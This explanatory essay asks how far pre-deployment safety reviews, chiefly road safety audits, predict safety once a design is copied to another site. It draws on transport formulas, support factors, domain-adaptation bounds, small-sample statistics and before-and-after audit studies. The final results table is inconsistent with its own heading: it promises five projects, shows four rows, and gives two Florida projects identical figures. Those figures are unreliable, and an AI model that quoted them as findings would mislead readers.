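# How far safety reviews before deployment predict the safety of designs moved to new sites

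## What a safety review examines and what changes when a design moves

A pre-deployment review is any check of a design's safety before the public uses it at a given site. Highway authorities review road schemes, hospitals review diagnostic software, and AI developers review models before release. A design is whatever people copy from place to place, such as the layout of a roundabout or a trained model with its settings. A site is a place and its conditions of use, which for a junction include the traffic, the local rules and drivers' habits.

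One town might draw up a junction layout, have an independent team audit it, and build it after the team finds nothing to change. If a second town likes the result and builds the same layout, this is transfer, the use of a reviewed design at a site other than the one where the review took place. How much the second town can conclude from the first town's clean audit depends on what the auditors examined, and much of that was specific to the first town.

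### The road safety audit

A road safety audit is a formal examination of a road scheme by a team independent of its designers. The team reports safety problems but does not certify the scheme as safe. National Highways' *GG 119 Road safety audit* (2025) sets out the current procedure for motorways and trunk roads (the main long-distance routes) in the United Kingdom. Transport Infrastructure Ireland's current standard, *Road Safety Audit* (2025), covers Irish national roads.

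The British and Irish standards both require at least two auditors. National Highways also requires that the team had no part in the scheme's conception, design, construction or operation, and recommends a leader with four years' experience of collision analysis or road engineering and five audits in the past twelve months. *Road Safety Auditing*, an introduction by the Chartered Institution of Highways & Transportation (CIHT), explains that audits use more than one auditor because the process is subjective by nature and a second person raises the chance of spotting a problem. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) likewise describes the auditors' estimates as qualitative. An audit under the British or Irish standard therefore produces no predicted number of collisions that anyone could later compare with the police record.

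The audit comes in stages, which the two countries number alike but do not define alike.

| Stage | UK motorways and trunk roads | Irish national roads |
|---|---|---|
| F | None | Before route choice: auditors compare the options, then audit the chosen one |
| 1 | End of preliminary design | End of preliminary design, before land acquisition |
| 2 | End of detailed design | End of detailed design, before the construction tender |
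| 3 | End of construction, preferably before opening, with visits by day and in darkness | End of construction, before opening where practicable, with visits by day and in darkness |
| 4 | After opening, from 12 months of collision records | Two to four months after opening, in the light of how road users actually behave |

Only the stages before opening count as pre-deployment review. Stage 4 is a modest form of in-service monitoring, the systematic collection of safety data once a design is in use.

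For each problem, the auditors describe its location, its nature and the type of collision or injury likely to follow, and recommend a remedy. National Highways forbids the word "must" in recommendations because readers could mistake them for instructions. The designer may accept the problem and the remedy, accept the problem but propose another remedy, or reject both with reasons. The designer and the highway authority then agree on an action. Irish auditors have more say, because they record whether they accept the designer's answer, and under TII's rules any remaining dispute goes to TII's head of road safety for a decision.

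"The layout passed its audit" can mean that the auditors found no problems, or that they found several and the designer fixed them. In the British procedure, it can also mean that the designer and the authority rejected some of the auditors' findings. The auditors sign only a statement that they carried out the audit according to the standard.

### Why compliance with standards is not enough

Meeting the same design standard in both towns does not show that a layout will be safe in the second, because compliance and safety are different properties. For this reason, both the British and the Irish documents state that an audit is not a check of compliance. American engineers call compliance "nominal safety". According to *Nominal and Substantive Safety*, a road has nominal safety if its features, such as lane width and sight distance, meet minimum design criteria. Substantive safety is the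 road's actual or expected record of crashes and injuries. The National Academies describe the traditional designer as treating the minimum criteria as the line between an unsafe road and an acceptably safe one.

*Guide to Road Safety Part 6* (Morgan, Tziotis and colleagues, 2009) listed reasons why a road that meets design standards may still be unsafe. Austroads' 2022 edition has since replaced it as the guidance of the Australian and New Zealand road agencies. Committees write standards with cost and traffic capacity in mind as well as safety. They write for common situations, which may not include the one at hand. A road that combines several minimum values can leave no room for error, and elements that are safe separately can mislead drivers when combined.

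*Can evolutionary theory explain the slow development of knowledge* (Elvik, 2017) takes a deeper objection from the road safety researcher Ezra Hauer, who calls the level of safety in road standards "unpremeditated". The people who set lane widths and minimum curve radii did not know how many accidents each choice would lead to. Later research has only partly filled this gap. Elvik compared recent American studies of curve radius, and all found more accidents on tighter curves, but the size of the effect varied, especially below a radius of about 200 metres. Safety on a curve also depends on the banking, the transition into the curve, any slope, the distance to the next curve, the number of lanes and whether the road is rural, and no study accounted for all of these. Elvik concludes that it is unclear how an engineer could apply these studies, singly or pooled, to a particular curve.

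### What the auditors take from the site

Auditors fill part of that gap with local knowledge, and they need a thick file of it. National Highways asks for speed limits and design speeds, traffic flows and queues, the routes that people on foot, bicycles and horses want to take, and at least the latest 36 months of collision records for the scheme and the adjoining road. The file should also mention what a visitor would miss, such as a school crossing patrol. Then the team goes to look. One of its prompts for a roundabout is whether the approach roads deflect vehicles enough for the likely approach speed. Another, for traffic signals, is whether a rising or setting sun will make them hard to see. (Turn the same signals ninety degrees to fit another street and the answer may change, with every dimension on the drawing still the same.)

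When the second town copies the layout, it gets the drawings, but the review file describes the original site. Conditions at the two sites can differ greatly if they are in different countries. The World Road Association, PIARC (2019), lists traffic mix, the main types of crash, the condition of vehicles, and drivers' competence and compliance among the issues facing audit systems in low- and middle-income countries. CIHT adds climate and the difficulty of law enforcement.

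British rules rarely allow a safety audit done for one site to be reused at another. National Highways exempts like-for-like maintenance from audit, but a replacement is like-for-like only if it has the same appearance, performance and position. A junction copied in another town does not qualify, and on a trunk road it would need its own audit. Even if a design stays at its original site, the authority has to repeat any design-stage audit that is more than five years old.

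The highway authority can mark some choices as strategic decisions, which it is unlikely to change whatever the audit finds, and National Highways gives junction type as an example. TII similarly tells auditors to allow for such choices already being expected to balance safety against other factors. The British checklist for preliminary design includes the question of whether the junction type suits the flows and speeds. But where the authority has declared the type a strategic decision, the auditors may have examined a roundabout's kerbs, signs and sight lines without being free to object to the choice of a roundabout, which is the feature the second town wants to copy.

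AI developers and their customers make comparable checks. In validation on held-out data, developers set aside some cases before training a model, then count its errors on those cases. Unlike a road audit, this produces an error rate, but if the held-out cases come from the same hospital as the training cases, the rate describes that hospital. In pre-release testing, the developer or an outside team gives the finished system tasks, often including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Road auditors decline to make such a claim. Because the claim covers one environment, the argument has to be reexamined when the system moves. The checks also vary in independence, since developers often run the validation and much of the testing themselves.

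### Three claims and the evidence each would need

People who rely on a passed review may be assuming any of three claims. The improvement claim is that the review makes the design safer. The prediction claim is that a design that passes will be safe in use, or at least safer than designs that do not pass. The transfer claim is that this prediction still holds at another site.

A review can make a design safer without predicting how safe it will be. If auditors catch two hazards in every scheme and miss the rest, every scheme improves, but a clean report gives almost no information about the hazards that remain. A test could also sort safe designs from unsafe ones very well while improving none of them, if nobody acted on the results. Either the improvement or the prediction could work in the first town and fail in the second.

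Showing that a design or a review improved safety requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened at the same site without it. If collisions across a county fall by a tenth, a junction that had ten a year would probably have had about nine without any works. If it now has seven, the works account for about two of the three fewer collisions. To judge audits, a researcher would want to compare similar schemes with and without one, and a study in Surrey that FHWA cites made roughly this comparison.

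Chance complicates every such comparison, because authorities tend to treat the places with the worst records. Regression to the mean is the tendency of a site chosen for an unusually bad record to improve by chance, whatever anyone does to it. Elvik works through a case with drivers instead of junctions, from South African company records that a book of 1971 had used to argue that discipline reduces accidents. The drivers had 162 accidents in one period, an average of 1.141 each, with a variance of 1.346. If nothing about the drivers changes, the expected number in the next period for a driver who had X accidents in the first is

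expected accidents = w × 1.141 + (1 − w) × X, where w = 1.141 / 1.346 ≈ 0.85.

The weight w is the share of the forecast that comes from the group average, and it is high here because the spread between drivers is little more than chance would produce. A driver with four accidents should therefore have about 1.6 in the next period, or 1.5 after adjusting for the fall in the total to 154. Elvik found that such forecasts came remarkably close to the recorded figures, leaving no difference to attribute to discipline. The same error affected early work on black spots (places with a concentration of accidents), where no evaluation before 1977 controlled for regression to the mean. Later work distinguished four confounding factors (regression to the mean, long-term trends, changes in traffic and the migration of accidents to other places), and the studies that controlled for three of them found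 no effect of the treatment. When collisions fall sharply after a town installs a new layout, the fall could therefore be due to chance, and another town that copies the layout might not see the same result.

Testing whether reviews predict safety requires a record of what reviewers found in many designs and of the harm that followed at each. The guidance is inconsistent on whether audits are even meant to predict safety. Morgan and colleagues insist that an audit does not rate a project as good or poor, but one page earlier they credit an audit that finds no deficiencies with "providing assurance of safety". The predictions are hard to test because designers fix many of the problems that auditors raise, so no one can observe whether the predicted collisions would have occurred. Cases where designers rejected the auditors' recommendations would provide a better test.

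Stage 4 is meant to supply the outcomes, but it does so inconsistently. TII removed the request for collision data from its stage 4 audits in 2017, and its schedule of schemes appears not to require a stage 4 audit for a new junction. National Highways requires no stage 4 report when a scheme has no recorded collisions in its first twelve months, so anyone who studied the reports alone would see only schemes that had collisions. Twelve months is also a short period for judging one junction. If collisions occur at random and average two a year over the long run, about one year in seven will have none, and about one in seven will have four or more.

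Comparing outcomes between sites also requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which harm can occur, such as vehicle miles, patients or conversations. If the first town's junction carries 10,000 vehicles a day and has two collisions a year, and the second town's carries 20,000 and has three, the second has more collisions but a lower rate, at 0.41 per million vehicles against 0.55. The rate is usually the fairer basis for comparing the two layouts, but the count matters to the hospital that receives the injured. National Highways asks its stage 4 auditors to look at both.

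The transfer claim needs evidence from new sites, because results from the first site cannot be enough. Outcomes at each new site should be compared with a local counterfactual, preferably across many sites that differ in the ways that might matter. Road engineers mostly carry results between places as crash modification factors, the numbers by which expected crashes are multiplied when a measure is introduced. A layout with a factor of 0.8 would turn five expected crashes a year into four. At a junction in another town with ten expected crashes a year, the same factor would leave eight, twice as many as in the first town, though the layout would have performed equally well in both. This assumes that the factor is still 0.8 in the second town, which is true only under conditions that need to be stated formally.

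## Theory: when a result from one site holds at another

Most of the formal work on these conditions comes from outside road safety. The most complete account is about medical trials, and its main formula applies to crash modification factors with little change.

### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures what a treatment does to people in each age group. Doctors in New York would like to use the result, but New Yorkers are older on average and nobody has run a trial there. If the treatment does the same for a 60-year-old in either city, and likewise at every other age, the doctors can take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. In symbols,

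P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The outcome is y, the treatment is x, the group is z, and Σ_z is the sum over all groups. P stands for probabilities in the trial city and P* for those in the new city. The expression do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, as the organisers of a trial do, rather than letting people choose it, because people who choose a treatment often differ from people who don't. The left side is the unknown result in New York. On the right, P(y | do(x), z) comes from the trial and P*(z) comes from New York's census.

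The formula holds only if the effects within each group z are the same in both cities. The trial cannot test this, because everyone in it lived in Los Angeles. The doctors have to assume it, based on what they know about the treatment and the two cities. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers seldom state such assumptions openly. They say researchers prefer to list "threats" to a result because doing so looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

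Reweighting by the wrong groups can make the estimate worse. Suppose the doctors have no record of age, only scores for language proficiency, which vary with age but have no effect on the treatment or the outcome. The scores differ between New York and Los Angeles. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers learn language skills younger, the average result from Los Angeles applies without reweighting. If the scores differ because the ages differ, the doctors do need to reweight. The data on scores and outcomes could be the same in both cases, so the doctors could not use them to work out which case they are in, however much they collected. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude from this that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

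A posted speed limit is this kind of proxy. It affects crashes mainly through the speeds people drive, and two towns with the same limit can have quite different speeds. Unlike age, speed may also change in response to a new layout. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss the equivalent case in medicine, where a biological marker such as cholesterol lies between the drug and the disease. The weights must then be the marker levels that occur under treatment in the new place. For a junction, the weights are the speeds that the layout produces in the second town, which the town cannot observe until it has built a junction with that layout.

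### Reweighting an invented junction

The figures in this example are invented. A junction layout has a crash modification factor of 0.6 for crashes between cars and 1.3 for crashes involving a bicycle. In the first town, 90% of the crashes expected without the layout are car crashes and 10% are bicycle crashes. In the second town, the shares are 40% and 60%. The table starts from 100 expected crashes in each town.

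| | First town | Second town, same factors | Second town, drivers yield less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes without the layout | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Car crashes with the layout | 54 | 24 | 24 |
| Cycle crashes without the layout | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Cycle crashes with the layout | 13 | 78 | 108 |
| All crashes with the layout | 67 | 102 | 132 |
| Overall factor | 0.67 | 1.02 | 1.32 |

A study in the first town would correctly report that the layout cut crashes by a third. In the second town, the same layout would have the same effect on each type of crash, but total crashes would rise by 2%. Planners there can work this out in advance if they know both factors, because the weights are each type's share of the crashes expected without the layout, and they can count those crashes in the town's own collision records.

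Working with factors is slightly less demanding than the formula itself. The formula needs each group's risk to be the same in both towns, with the layout and without it. The factors need only the ratio of the two risks to be the same, whatever the starting level. (Calibration of a crash prediction model, which adjusts its predictions to agree with local counts, corrects the starting level in a similar way.)

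The assumption fails in the last column. The layout depends on drivers yielding to cyclists, and drivers in the second town yield less, so the cycle factor there is 1.8. Reweighting the first town's results still gives 1.02, but the true figure is 1.32. No other weights could give 1.32, since a weighted average of 0.6 and 1.3 cannot be more than 1.3.

Finer groups could correct the forecast. Suppose the cycle factor is 1.1 for drivers who usually yield and 2.1 for those who usually do not. If drivers who usually yield account for 80% of the expected cycle crashes in the first town and 30% in the second, the overall cycle factors are 1.3 and 1.8, and the transport formula works again. But someone has to suspect that yielding matters and measure it in both towns. The first town also needs enough cycle crashes to estimate two factors instead of one.

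Adjusting for the groups that researchers happen to measure may not be enough to predict a result at another site. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested this on two projects in which many laboratories ran the same social science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they used data from one to predict the result at the other, adjusting for participants' traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The prediction intervals contained the actual result less often than they should have, even though the laboratories had followed the same procedure as closely as they could. Jin and colleagues also cite work on welfare-to-work experiments, where changes in the measured traits explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

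Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standard scale, the unexplained difference between two sites was often smaller than the difference in measured traits. The measured difference can therefore be used as a rough guide to how wide a prediction interval should be. Intervals built this way were reliable, and narrower than a worst-case calculation would give. Jin and colleagues limit this finding to settings where experimenters try to keep everything the same and the sites differ through many small accidents. They would not expect it to hold if one study recruited university students and the next only middle-aged people. Moving a layout from a town with few cyclists to a town with many looks more like that excluded case.

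### Support factors

In the invented example, drivers' yielding is a support factor, a condition that a measure needs to work. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright based her account of transfer on such factors. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), she separates the claim "it works somewhere", which a good randomised trial can establish, from the claim "it will work for us", which a policymaker needs.

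Cartwright writes the outcome Y for each person as

Y = a + bX + W,

where X is the treatment, a is a starting level, W is the net contribution of other causes and b is how much a unit of the treatment does for that person. The value of b depends on the person's support factors. It may be large for someone who has all of them, and zero or even negative for someone else. A trial measures only the average of b over the people in it. That average carries over if every combination of support factors is as common in the new place as it was in the trial, and otherwise a match would be an accident of the numbers. Cartwright expects this to be rare.

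This is the transport formula again, with each combination of support factors as a group z. Cartwright doubts whether anyone can list those groups. She criticises a housing experiment whose researchers warned against extrapolating to families unlike those they studied. They described the families at length, even noting that they were organised enough to complete an application. It looked to her as if the researchers had listed every characteristic they could think of without explaining which ones the effect depended on.

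Some of the best-known failures of transfer involved support factors that nobody had listed. Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, but the same policy failed in California. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) reports that California introduced the smaller classes quickly and on a large scale. It had to hire many teachers with less experience and take rooms from other activities that had helped pupils. The roll-out itself used up the support factors, so a check before transfer could have missed the problem. A survey of California's schools the year before might have found good teachers and enough rooms.

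In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a programme that combined food for young children with education for their mothers reduced malnutrition. A project in Bangladesh copied it, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as outside them. The education had partly worked, since carers in the project's areas knew more about feeding children. But families often gave the child the project's food in place of the usual ration, which then went to someone else. In rural Bangladesh, men did the shopping, and where a wife lived with her husband's mother, the mother-in-law was in charge of the household's women. So, unlike in Tamil Nadu, the mother who received the food and lessons often did not decide what her child ate. Cartwright argues that the same general principle may well have held in both places, but that the project wrongly described it in terms of mothers rather than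 whoever decides what the child eats. A painted crossing that worked in one town could fail in another for the same reason, if drivers there did not stop at it.

Hardie and Cartwright recommend asking how a measure works before copying it. If cameras in a car park work by deterring thieves, they need to be visible, but if they work by helping the police to catch thieves, they should be hidden and there have to be police nearby. They apply the same reasoning to speed cameras. They also suggest a "premortem", in which the people planning a transfer imagine that it has failed and ask how that happened. They admit that this has little theoretical status, but it might have led someone in California to ask about the supply of teachers.

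According to *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), showing that a policy can help somebody in a new place requires evidence of only two facts: the policy can play the same causal role in both places, and a complete set of support factors is present for some individuals in the new one. These facts would not show that the policy does more good than harm overall, or how much. A town that applied this account to the invented layout might find that its drivers do not yield and so expect a cycle factor above 1.3, but it could not tell whether the factor would be 1.4 or 1.8.

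### A ceiling on the error of a moved classifier

Theorists of machine learning have produced a result with numbers in it, though it covers a narrower case. It concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, such as scans with and without a tumour. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how often a classifier will be wrong at a new site, which they call the target, given its performance at the source, where its developers trained and tested it. Leaving out a correction for limited samples, the limit is

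ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The classifier is h, and its error rate at the target is ε_T(h). Validation on held-out cases from the source measures the source error, ε_S(h).

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the cases at the two sites differ. Any two classifiers of the kind under study disagree on some share of cases at the source and some share at the target. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares that any pair can produce. Because the divergence depends only on where classifiers disagree, a hospital could estimate it from scans without diagnoses. In practice, researchers approximate it by training another classifier to guess which site a case came from, and the better it guesses, the larger the estimated divergence. The resulting limit can be far too pessimistic. If one hospital prints its name in the corner of every scan, a flexible enough classifier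 can tell the hospitals apart perfectly, which pushes the limit above 100% and makes it useless, even if the printed name doesn't make diagnoses less accurate.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve at the two sites. If λ is large, no single classifier works well at both. Unlike the divergence, λ depends on the right answers at the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually requires at least some labelled data (cases with known answers) from the target.

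The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*, in three steps. First, the error of h at the target is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. Second, by the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher at the target than at the source. Third, h and h* can disagree at the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Since the source and target errors of h* add up to λ, the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½ d(S, T) plus λ.

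An invented example shows what can go wrong when nobody measures λ. Two hospitals receive exactly the same mix of scans, so the divergence is zero. But 20% of the scans show small lesions, which the source hospital classes as harmless and the target hospital classes as needing treatment. A classifier with a 5% error rate at the source will have an error rate between 15% and 25% at the target. Nobody could detect this difference from the scans without diagnoses, because the mix of scans is the same at both hospitals. As with the changed cycle factor, the right answer for a given case differs between sites. Ben-David and colleagues write that they expect differences in labelling between sites to be small in practice. That is an assumption about the sites, and it plays much the same role as the assumption of equal effects within groups in the transport formula.

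More data from the source would not solve the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the limit and describes two target problems that look identical in the source data but require different answers. A method that learns only from the source cannot guarantee low error on both. The same work mentions a recent approach, more cautious than most reviews, in which the learner also receives unlabelled cases from the target and may refuse to make predictions there.

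Some labelled cases from the target site help. Ben-David and colleagues considered a mixed error rate that gives weight α to errors at the target and 1 − α to errors at the source. It differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ). If ½ d(S, T) + λ is 0.2, raising α from zero to one half reduces the largest possible gap from 0.2 to 0.1. But a small batch of target cases gives a noisy estimate, so the best weight depends on how many cases each site can supply and how different the sites are.

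### Limits set by small numbers

All these quantities have to come from counts, and counts of serious harm are usually small and often zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It recommended a rule from the statistician Hanley: if an event has not happened in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

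The rule follows from a short calculation. If a design fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the limit is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million uses by the public would lead to about 10,000 failures.

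The limit applies only to the conditions of the trials. Suppose that testers make 300 runs of a vehicle without a failure, 285 by day and 15 at night, because 5% of traffic at the first site is at night. A vehicle that failed on 18% of night runs would still have a one in twenty chance of completing all 15 without a failure. At the first site, this fault would add only 0.9% to the overall failure rate, so the limit of 1% is sound there. At a second site where half the traffic is at night, the same fault would cause failures on 9% of runs. The trials also have to be independent. A hundred runs on one empty street provide much weaker evidence than a hundred independent trials, and the same is true of red-team tests of AI systems (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) in which many prompts are variants of one idea.

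Some statisticians object to using the 95% limit as if it were an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that reviewers should combine the clean record with whatever else they know, and that deliberately cautious upper limits can distort later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that pessimism builds up when several such limits are combined. A reviewer who adds up ten hazards at 1% each gets a total of 10%, though all ten are very unlikely to be at their limits together. These are good reasons not to treat 3/n as a forecast, but they help the second town less, because much of its other knowledge comes from the first town, and using that knowledge requires the assumptions already described.

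The second town could instead build the layout and watch for a rise in crashes. The size of record it needs follows from a standard formula, which McGill University's *Sample Size Rates* reproduces from a handbook on field trials of treatments for tropical diseases. For two periods of equal length, where r is the crash rate in the second period divided by the rate in the first, the number of crashes expected in the first period must be about

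(1.96 + 0.84)² (1 + r) / (r − 1)² = 7.84 (1 + r) / (r − 1)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, so the test misses a real change of this size one time in five.

| Rise in crashes | r | Crashes expected in the first period | Length of each period at a site with two crashes a year |
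|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 431 | 216 years |
| 50% | 1.5 | 78 | 39 years |
| 100% | 2 | 24 | 12 years |
| 200% | 3 | 8 | 4 years |

The town would need 39 years of records before the change and another 39 after it to detect a 50% rise at a junction with two crashes a year. With the invented layout, the second town would have about 50% more crashes than the first town's factor of 0.67 had led it to expect, and it could easily fail to notice for many years. The formula assumes that only the layout changed the crash rate and that the counts vary only by chance, so real data would usually require more crashes than it gives.

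Pooling sites shortens the wait. Forty junctions with two crashes a year each would have about 80 in a single year, enough to detect an average rise of 50% after one more year. But the pooled figure describes only the average site. The total would also rise by 50% if crashes stayed the same at 30 of the junctions and tripled at the other 10. The average might be enough for a national authority, but a town that wants to know which group its junction belongs to would still have to rely on that junction's few crashes a year, unless it knows what the 10 junctions have in common.

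### Whether anything transfers between unique sites

Someone could object that no two junctions have the same drivers, slopes and sight lines, so a result from one is never evidence about another. Some of the theory seems to support this objection. Cartwright describes herself as "inclined to suspect that everything is different", and points out that three toasters on sale in Oxford, all made for the same job, probably differ inside. In Pearl and Bareinboim's framework, an analyst marks every mechanism that might differ between two places, and an analyst who marks all of them has no basis for applying any result from one place to the other.

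The trouble with the objection is that it counts all differences equally. The second town's junction has different street names, and nobody thinks that this affects the crash modification factor. Only differences that alter the effect matter, and Pearl and Bareinboim show that some differences that look important can drop out. If people in one city are simply more likely to seek a treatment than people in the other, the result of a randomised trial carries over unchanged, because random assignment removed the influence of personal choice. Likewise, a town that installs a layout more often than its neighbour has not thereby changed what the layout does at a given junction. (Few road studies are randomised, though, so a researcher would first have to separate the effect of the layout from the reasons for choosing the site.)

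The objection would also rule out too much. The same junction has different drivers next year, so if uniqueness prevented results from transferring between towns, a review could not predict safety even at its own site. Cartwright reports that the econometrician David Hendry holds a similar view about economies and expects a causal model that was accurate yesterday to be wrong today, but few people would expect this of a model of road surface friction.

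Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, gives two examples of causes that work almost everywhere. Magnets attract metal objects, and the Heimlich manoeuvre clears blocked airways in almost anyone because it relies on parts of the body that nearly all people share. Results like these can apply in settings very unlike the original study. They still have limits, such as the weight a magnet can lift, but people know roughly where those limits are because they know how the cause works.

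The reply to the objection is therefore only as good as the account of how the design works. A roundabout that deflects vehicles makes a fast straight path awkward, which should slow drivers in most places. A layout that relies on drivers giving way depends on a habit that differs between towns. An engineer who knows this can tell which differences to check before copying either design. The first town's crash figures alone don't show which differences matter, so an engineer who has only those would do better to look at how much the factor varies across many different sites.

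## Before-and-after studies of audited roads

Several researchers have tried to measure the effect of road safety audits by comparing the number of crashes before and after them. Their estimates range from almost no change to a fall of more than half. Much of this variation comes from how they estimated the number of crashes that would have happened without the audits.

### Audited and unaudited schemes in Surrey

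The simplest way to make that estimate is to look at similar schemes that had no audit. According to the Federal Highway Administration, sites with audited schemes in Surrey, a county in southern England, averaged 2.08 fatal and injury crashes a year before the works and 0.83 afterwards. At comparable sites with unaudited schemes, the average fell only from 2.6 to 2.34.

Both groups had new works, so the comparison accounts for the improvement that road schemes bring without an audit. If the audited sites had improved by the same 10% as the unaudited sites, they would have had about 1.87 crashes a year afterwards. They had 0.83, which gives auditing a crash modification factor of about 0.44. Only one of the later studies produced an estimate close to this.

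The reliability of the figure depends on the number of schemes and on how the county chose which ones to audit. If each group had five schemes and the county counted crashes for one year on either side, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. With twenty schemes in each group, it would do so about one time in fifty. Selection could produce the gap however many schemes there were. If the county audited schemes meant to cut crashes, such as remodelled junctions, and left out schemes with other aims, such as a new entrance to a housing estate, the audited sites would improve more even if the auditors never found anything.

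FHWA presents the Surrey figures to American road agencies as proof that audits work. *The Road Safety Audit and Road Safety Inspection* (2012), by the Dutch research institute SWOV, also pointed to the value of audits in other countries, when the Netherlands had little experience of its own. Both assume that results from one place apply in another. But an audit can only remove hazards that the local designers left in, so a county with careless designers would gain more than one with careful designers.

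### Empirical Bayes

Most evaluators have no group of unaudited schemes to compare with. Many audits also take place because a road has a bad crash record, so regression to the mean can make them look effective. The usual remedy is empirical Bayes, which combines a site's crash record with the record of similar sites. *Road Safety Audits* (Nabors, Gross and colleagues, 2012) sets it out in seven steps for an FHWA-sponsored evaluation. The example below uses invented figures and merges some of the steps.

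A junction has 24 crashes in three years. The town audits it, makes the recommended changes and counts 17 crashes in the next three years, an apparent fall of 29%.

1. Researchers gather a reference group of similar junctions that nobody has altered and fit a crash prediction model to them. For a junction with this much traffic, the model predicts 4 crashes a year, or μ = 12 in three years.
2. They work out how much weight the model's prediction should have, using w = 1 / (1 + kμ). The number k comes from the reference group and measures how much similar junctions differ from one another beyond chance. With k = 0.25, w = 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 12) = 0.25.
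3. They combine the prediction with the junction's own count: 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 24 = 21. On this estimate, three of the 24 crashes were bad luck that would probably not have recurred.
4. They carry the estimate forward. Traffic and crash reporting change over time, and here the model predicts 10.8 crashes for the second three years, 10% fewer than for the first. Without the audit, the junction would have had about 21 × 0.9 = 18.9.
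5. They divide the actual count by this figure: 17 / 18.9 = 0.90. The fall is about 10%, a third of what it first appeared to be.

The weight w is much lower here than the 0.85 for the South African drivers, because junctions differ more from one another than those drivers do. The standard error of the result is about 0.26, so data from one junction could not show whether the audit had helped.

The estimate also depends on the reference group. If the model had predicted 2 crashes a year instead of 4 at similar junctions, the same steps would give a factor of 1.12, and the audit would appear to have made the junction more dangerous.

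### The same junctions under two methods

Tay, Mishra and de Barros (2010), in *Expected Effects of In-Service Road Safety Reviews*, studied 22 locations in Alberta, Canada, mostly junctions, where teams had carried out safety reviews between 2000 and 2002. These reviews took place after the roads had opened, so the reviewers could look at real crashes, which auditors of a new design cannot do.

Tay and colleagues first compared each location with a similar one nearby, over three years before and three years after. They had enough data for 18 locations. Total collisions fell by 4.9%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. They also weighted collisions by severity, counting an injury collision as 3.5 collisions with only property damage and a fatal collision as 9.5. The weighted total fell by 16.8%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so neither fall is large compared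 with its uncertainty.

In one of their tests, a weighted fall this large had only a 0.6% probability of arising by chance. But this overstates the statistical significance, because a chi-square test assumes that every unit in the total is a separate event, and here a single injury collision counts as 3.5 units. Collisions may still have become less severe, as Tay and colleagues suggest from the contrast between the two totals, though they warn that other weights could change the result.

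Tay and colleagues then applied empirical Bayes to the 11 locations that already had a suitable prediction model. Collisions were 5% to 21% lower than expected at the three locations on provincial highways, and 6% to 39% higher than expected at all eight in the city of Calgary. The results of the two methods differ most at the junction of 17 Avenue and 12 Street, where total collisions fell by 32% relative to the comparison site but rose by 39% relative to the model.

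It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth. Empirical Bayes accounts for regression to the mean, unlike the simple comparison, but its models were, in Tay and colleagues' words, "quite rudimentary", and the traffic figures used in them were estimates from peak-hour counts. The test for choosing comparison sites was also flawed, because noisier data made it easier to pass. A site qualified only if its collisions had moved in step with those at the reviewed location, meaning an odds ratio close to 1. One junction passed with a ratio of 1.85 because its yearly counts varied so much that anything from −1.4 to 3.4 would have passed.

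Tay and colleagues concluded that reviews improve safety on average "regardless of whether the recommendations from the reviews were adopted". They had asked several transport agencies which recommendations had been carried out but could not find out. They suggest the Hawthorne effect, a temporary change in behaviour due to extra attention, as one possible explanation. That seems unlikely at a road junction, since few drivers would know it had been reviewed. If the agencies made no changes, chance is a more natural explanation for a fall of 4.9% with a standard deviation of 10.

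### Five projects where the work was done

To avoid uncertainty about follow-up, Nabors and colleagues chose only projects where the authority had carried out measures from the audit and where data existed for similar roads in the same area. Five projects in four American states met both conditions. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Road Safety Audits (RSA)*, four were audits of existing roads, and only Immokalee Road in Florida was audited at the design stage.

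The table gives their preferred estimate for each project. The last column, calculated from the standard errors, shows the range that would contain the true factor about 95% of the time.

| Project | Crashes after the changes | Crashes expected without them | Crash modification factor (standard error) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead Parkway, Arizona | 44 | 84.5 | 0.46 (0.16) | 0.15 to 0.77 |
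| State Route 101, Tennessee | 128 | 146.7 | 0.86 (0.12) | 0.64 to 1.09 |
| Collier Boulevard, Florida (two junctions) | 117 | 129.3 | 0.89 (0.13) | 0.63 to 1.15 |
| Immokalee Road, Florida | 117 | 129.3 | 0.89 (0.13) | 0.63 to 1.15 |
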